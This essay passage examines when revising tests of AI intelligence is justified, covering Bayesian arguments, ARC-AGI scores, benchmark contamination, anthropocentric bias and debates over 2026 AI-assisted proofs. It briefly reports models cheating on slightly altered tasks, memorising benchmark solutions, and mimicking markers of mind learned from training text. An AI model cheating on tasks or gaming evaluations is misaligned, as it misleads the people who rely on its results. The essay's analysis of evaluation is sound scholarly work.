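Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a capacity (p), a 90% chance that it would pass a test if it has the capacity (a), and a 30% chance that it would pass if it doesn't (b). A pass should raise the 10% to 25%. If the researcher still says 10% afterwards and has not changed p or a, then b must have risen from 30% to 90%. Raising b in this way would be moving the goalposts, unless the researcher has found an independent reason for the change.

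To check for such reasons, the organisers could ask researchers in advance which flaws would make them discount a pass. They could also show any new objection to judges who don't know whether the model passed. A follower of Block might set a and b equal from the start. A pass should then leave their opinion unchanged, and it would be unfair to accuse them of changing the rules.

The study should also include models that fail. An enthusiast might respond to a failure by lowering a, arguing that the wording was confusing or the task required too much memory. The same checks should apply to that revision. Asking for similar estimates before an experiment on apes or toddlers would show whether researchers treat machines differently.

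Following the same people over time would also show whether those who once trusted a test change their minds about it or just stop mentioning it. But writing down a criterion may make people stick to it, so the study could underestimate how often researchers move the goalposts in ordinary argument. The organisers could correct for this by randomly choosing some researchers to estimate a and b only after learning the result. If these researchers gave a higher b after a pass than the others had given beforehand, the difference would measure how much knowing the result had changed their opinion of the test.

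## When is revising a criterion justified?

Comparing researchers' estimates before and after a result would show who had changed their standards, but not whether they were right to change them. Someone who learns that a model was trained on the answers to a test should trust the test less, even if they learn this the day after the model passes. The five questions are a rough way to tell such corrections from excuses. Each has exceptions, and the idea behind them comes from an older argument in the philosophy of science about when it is reasonable to defend a theory against contrary evidence.

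### Neptune and the epicycles

Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos noted that scientists rarely give up a theory because one observation contradicts it. They keep its central claims and adjust the assumptions around them. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. He called it degenerating if the adjustments only make the theory fit each new piece of counter-evidence.

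*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, applies this distinction to AI. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated its position, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Defenders of the Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding epicycles, small extra circles in the planets' motion, which fitted old observations but did not predict new ones. According to the essay, critics of AI may revise a test if they have a positive account of what is missing and stake new predictions on it.

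Ullman's altered stories fit the Neptune pattern fairly well, because the suspicion behind them led other researchers to find failures in GPT-4. Hofstadter's switch from chess to music fits it less well.

But a revision that makes a clear prediction can still be wrong. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, because this time the error was in Newton's theory of gravity. Lakatos also accepted that people can often recognise a degenerating programme only in hindsight. He allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they admitted its poor record. A defender of the octopus argument could do the same by conceding that GPT-3 could add.

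### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The main example in *Summits and Goalposts* is a series of tests begun by the AI researcher François Chollet. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and devised visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize foundation has since released two harder versions.

| Version | What it tests | Early machine scores | Later machine scores |
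|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out the rule behind a grid puzzle | About 5% | About 80% (late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Interpreting symbols and combining several rules | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 91% (winner of the 2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Playing games with no stated rules or goal | Under 1% | 81% or 100%, depending on the setup (December 2026) |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Passing one version therefore doesn't show that a machine has AGI, and the foundation says openly that its tests must advance as AI does. It also tests people, who can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, and reports machine successes prominently.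 GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Each new version of ARC-AGI amounted to a prediction that current models would fail at something people can do. These predictions were right at first, but not for long. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% by December. The new versions were good at finding weaknesses in the models of the day, but those weaknesses were not lasting limits of machines.

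The 100% came from a setup that preserves a model's reasoning from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, the same model scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar gap. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense long records. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but it is less fair for comparing models with people, who can remember their reasoning between moves.

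Narrow programs have also done surprisingly well. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, for $0.000035 each. As with chess, these results are an independent reason to treat a good score as weaker evidence of general intelligence.

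The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. This revision could be harder to defend, because ordinary people could do the earlier tasks, but many may never have had an idea that would count as an invention. Unless the foundation shows that people can pass, a machine's failure will be weak evidence that it falls short of human intelligence.

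### For and against the five questions

Revising a criterion is easier to justify if someone stated the objection before a system passed, because nobody can have invented it to explain away the result. McCarthy's complaint about brute force and Shieber's about short conversations were both made in advance. But some flaws become visible only when a machine does well. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which nobody could have discovered before the models existed. OpenAI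 had little reason to make machines look bad. An early objection can also be a poor one, such as Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet from felt emotion, which is older than the Turing test.

Critics should say what would pass a revised test because otherwise no result can show that they are wrong. But a published pass mark gives developers something to train for. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A partial solution is to publish the kind of task and the human scores but keep the questions secret, as ARC Prize does with part of its tests. Some concepts may also have no exact threshold. People can agree that a philosopher understands English and a parrot doesn't without agreeing on what test score would show understanding.

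One reason to give a test of understanding to humans is that most people understand things, so if most of them fail the test, failing it doesn't show a lack of understanding. But equal scores don't always indicate equal understanding, since a pocket calculator can do arithmetic as well as a person. Humans and machines also have to be tested under matching conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

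A revision that predicts new failures comes closest to what Lakatos wanted, because its predictions could turn out to be wrong. But predicting that a current model will fail at something is easy, and if enough critics guess, some will be right. Other objections, such as Block's, don't predict failures at all.

Finally, a revision is more suspect when critics reject a pass on a test they proposed themselves. But they may have found another real flaw, as the critics of WinoGrande did, and critics have no duty to accept a test they never trusted. Critics can still support a late objection with evidence, but if they won't say what would count as a pass, or set a standard that most people fail, no machine can prove them wrong.

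### How much a pass should count

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.20 chance that a system has some capacity. The researcher expects it to pass a test with probability 0.95 if it has the capacity and 0.50 if it doesn't. Applying Bayes' theorem as before, with p = 0.20, a = 0.95 and b = 0.50, the credence after a pass is

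(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.19 / 0.59 ≈ 0.32,

and after a failure it is

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.01 / 0.41 ≈ 0.02.

The table shows what happens to this researcher's credence of 0.20 when a and b change.

| Situation | a | b | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Contamination helps systems without the capacity to pass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
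| Faulty marking rejects many correct answers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Critics would explain away any pass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No machine can pass, whatever its capacities | 0 | 0 | – | 0.20 |

Contamination is a good reason to give a pass less weight, but also to give a failure less weight. If a model can easily pass without the capacity, failing is a strange result and weaker evidence that the capacity is missing. Faulty marking also makes both passes and failures less reliable. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. Memorised solutions made models look better than they were, while tests that rejected correct programs made them look worse.

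The probability of a pass is pa + (1 − p)b. Multiplying each possible later credence by the probability of the result that leads to it, and adding the two products, gives

pa + p(1 − a) = p.

The credence before the test is therefore a weighted average of the two possible credences afterwards. In the example, 0.59 × 0.32 + 0.41 × 0.02 is about 0.20. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from. So if a failure would lower the researcher's credence, a pass must raise it, as long as both results are possible.

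The two changes don't have to be the same size. In the example, a failure takes away 0.18 and a pass adds 0.12, so Ullman could consistently hold that a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. But a critic can't consistently treat failures as evidence against a machine while planning to treat any pass as no evidence.

A test that no machine could pass gives no evidence about whether a machine has the capacity. Everyone should expect it to fail either way, so the credence stays at 0.20. If machines can pass but critics would explain away every pass, neither result should change the critics' minds. They may still have good reasons for their doubts, but the test doesn't supply them.

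### Whether machines should face the same standard as people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They complain that some sceptical hypotheses are revised each time a machine succeeds, so that they predict failure just beyond what it can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do, without trying to "peer inside their heads". They add that the models already exceed what we demand of individual people.

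The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on the same page that knowing how a system was built is evidence, not bias. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing imitations. We know that other people have brains like ours and learned things somewhat as we did, so their behaviour is good evidence that they are doing what we do when we think. Maudlin would also trust the behaviour of a silicon-based alien more than a computer's, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

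Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters. In the example above, it could justify a lower p or a higher b for a machine than for a person. This gives a critic a reason to ask for more evidence. Maudlin's example of the alien also shows that he isn't simply favouring humans. But his argument doesn't justify ignoring the evidence. Just as a careful shopper can cut the fruit open, researchers can now add evidence from inside a model to evidence from its behaviour, as van Duijn and colleagues point out.

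When another reader asked whether sufficiently good output alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no, because a look-up table like Block's could produce the same output. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good output needn't be larger than the universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Chen and colleagues start from the idea that general intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but they treat the demand for a body as a human-centred bias. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that their starting point is itself human-centred and could include tasks involving movement. Leaving those tasks out may be sensible, but Chen and colleagues need a reason for doing so, just as a sceptic needs a reason for adding a requirement.

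### The gaming problem

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews identified a more specific reason to treat machines differently, which they call the gaming problem. Language models learn from text in which people express feelings, explain their reasoning and describe what minds do. A model can therefore reproduce the markers we look for whether or not it has what they normally indicate. Training alone could produce this resemblance, without any intent to deceive. An animal that nurses a wound hasn't learned to do so from descriptions of pain.

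Sceptics give this worry different weights. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes a method for combining evidence about whether an AI is conscious. For language models, the method gives a credence of 0.397 on an optimistic reading of the public evidence and 0.005 on a sceptical reading, in which the models show only the signs that their training in effect rewarded. The paper traces this eightyfold difference to particular disagreements that further research could narrow, such as whether a model's reports about itself reliably match its later behaviour.

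The gaming problem raises b for markers that are common in the training data. It applies much less to a new task that does not closely resemble anything in that data, or to an experiment that alters a model's internal activity, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. The problem is therefore a good reason to look for different kinds of evidence, but not to dismiss every kind.

### Anthropocentric bias

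Millière and Rathkopf think that people worry so much about overestimating language models that they neglect the opposite mistake of underestimating them. One form of this mistake, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows that the model lacks the capacity being tested. A model may fail for other reasons, but researchers warn about this less often than about models succeeding for the wrong reasons.

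A model may fail a test because of an auxiliary demand, a skill the task requires besides the one being tested. For example, language models solved puzzles about letter sequences but did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the altered puzzles required counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool for running code.

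A model can also fail a test it has the ability to pass because it has too little computing time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model answering a WinoGrande question about someone who tries to put glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few internal steps the model favours "jars", but after more steps it correctly favours "glow sticks". They also describe small networks that had learned a general method of addition but still made mistakes because memorised answers interfered with it.

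Almost any failure might have an auxiliary cause, so enthusiasts can abuse such explanations, just as sceptics can abuse claims of contamination. The best check is to remove the supposed obstacle and run the test again. Lampinen did this when he gave models examples, and OpenAI did it when it let a model keep its reasoning during the ARC-AGI-3 games. By contrast, GPT-4 still failed Ullman's stories after Pi and colleagues explained transparency to it, so a failure to understand transparency didn't explain the result.

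Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of bias mechanistic chauvinism, which is the assumption that a machine lacks a capacity merely because it does the task differently from a person. They think it matters whether the machine's method is general, not whether people use it. They also warn against writing facts about biology into the definition of a capacity. If understanding requires neurons by definition, a silicon computer can't understand anything, but that conclusion comes from the definition, not from an experiment.

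### Denials of principle

A person can deny on principle that a machine could have some capacity. In the calculation, this amounts to setting p at zero, so no test result can change it. Searle's argument works this way for programs, and the octopus argument does for models trained only on text. Such positions are coherent and may be true, but they are not empirical findings, and failed tests can't support them.

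Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine will ever have AGI, a claim they call "modal and universal". They write that faulty benchmarks are "contingent and particular", so finding faults in them doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

Their main argument is that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. In one of their examples, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged across players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

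½(1.5) + ½(0.6) = 1.05.

But over many rounds a typical player's wealth changes by a factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

a round, a loss of about 5%. Machine learning can guarantee good performance only on cases that resemble its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases that don't.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that success is impossible, though. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain copes with such situations without preparation, and they hold that the brain is physical, so at least one physical system can do it. They reply that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements needed to model a brain. But a language model doesn't need to simulate a whole brain to answer a new question, so they still have to show that no simpler method would be good enough.

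They also make the testable prediction that evaluations with hidden, constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with what is absent from their training. GPT-6.2 Astra's success at unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 counts against this prediction, but it doesn't refute the claim about all possible machines.

Other denials concern a particular design. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane says that a mind needs a single point of view, and he doubts that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once could have one. No test score would resolve this objection, but a system with a different architecture might.

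### Many critics and mixed motives

Chen and colleagues' complaint about retreating hypotheses is easier to support against one person than against a whole field. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Brian Leiter asked readers about their article, and the replies set different standards. One reader wanted a machine to match a person while using no more energy or space. Others stressed having a body, or going beyond the training data instead of filling gaps within it. Another doubted that "an LLM" is a single thing that could be intelligent at all. At least one philosopher thought the models had been at human level for more than two years.

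Suppose a hundred critics each hold one fixed criterion, and machines meet ten more of the criteria every year. The satisfied critics stop objecting, and the rest go on naming things machines can't do. The critics then seem to raise their demands every year, although none of them has changed their criterion. Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires following what that person said over time, as is possible with Hofstadter. A single critic can also fairly require several things at once. Someone who always required both conversation and perception isn't moving the goalposts by asking about perception after a machine has learned to converse.

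Motives also make it harder to judge whether a revision is justified. In Johnson's account of the Nature article for the University of California, co-author Mikhail Belkin says that the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism. The mathematician András Juhász similarly writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and that recent statements often confuse this fear with the question of what mathematics is for.

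Such fears may explain why someone looks hard for an objection, but they don't make the objection false. A mathematician who is afraid of losing a job can still be right that nobody can follow a proof, and a company that profits from high scores can be right that a test underrates its model. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, and it matters most when nobody else can check the claim. On Daily Nous, one reader complained that Chen and colleagues presented their conclusion as what remains once people avoid bias. The reader thought a good enough argument wouldn't need the suggestion that its opponents are biased.

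### Sceptics and the proofs of autumn 2026

Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving. In February, they thought leading models had reached both. The third, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, would show superhuman ability, but they didn't require it for general intelligence because few people reach it.

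Machines soon came much closer to that tier. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that the proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Whether solving a famous problem is a revolutionary breakthrough is debatable, because it may not change how people do mathematics.

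One objection applied only to the first result. OpenAI's proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid, and Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seemed to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The objection was clear, and a better proof could answer it. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, did so by proving that solutions to the equations can blow up with no outside force.

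Others objected that people had learned little from the proofs. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said this about the Navier–Stokes solution. This standard wasn't new. In April, Bessis (2026) had quoted the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, in *The fall of the theorem economy* as saying that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. But the standard measures how much readers learn from a proof. If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis in a way nobody else could follow, people would regret the obscurity without doubting the author's intelligence.

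The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, questioned how far the achievement would generalise. In October, after OpenAI released a large batch of further proofs, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality at all. To decide, he wanted to know the procedure, the architecture, the training data and how often the system failed. These requests are reasonable, and the answers could have supported either possibility.

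In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it didn't mean AGI had arrived. He argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Few other fields can check answers so exactly, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other subjects.

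That prediction gives his argument about scope some independent support. His argument about human guidance is weaker. It suggests that Claude couldn't yet replace a brilliant mathematician, but we don't hold most people to that standard. It also fits the Navier–Stokes result poorly, since the agents there worked autonomously under OpenAI's general direction. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. But Claude can do more than prove theorems, such as explain what checkmate is, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

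Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, makes the claim about scope more precise. He regards pure mathematics as the best possible case for AI agents because a theorem states exactly what counts as success. In other fields, he argues, experts have to write such specifications at great expense, and models often fail or cheat when a familiar task changes slightly. Researchers could test the claim about small changes by slightly altering tasks in law, engineering or medicine and comparing how much performance drops for models and for human professionals. Neither Kruer nor Marcus says how small the difference would have to be to change their minds.
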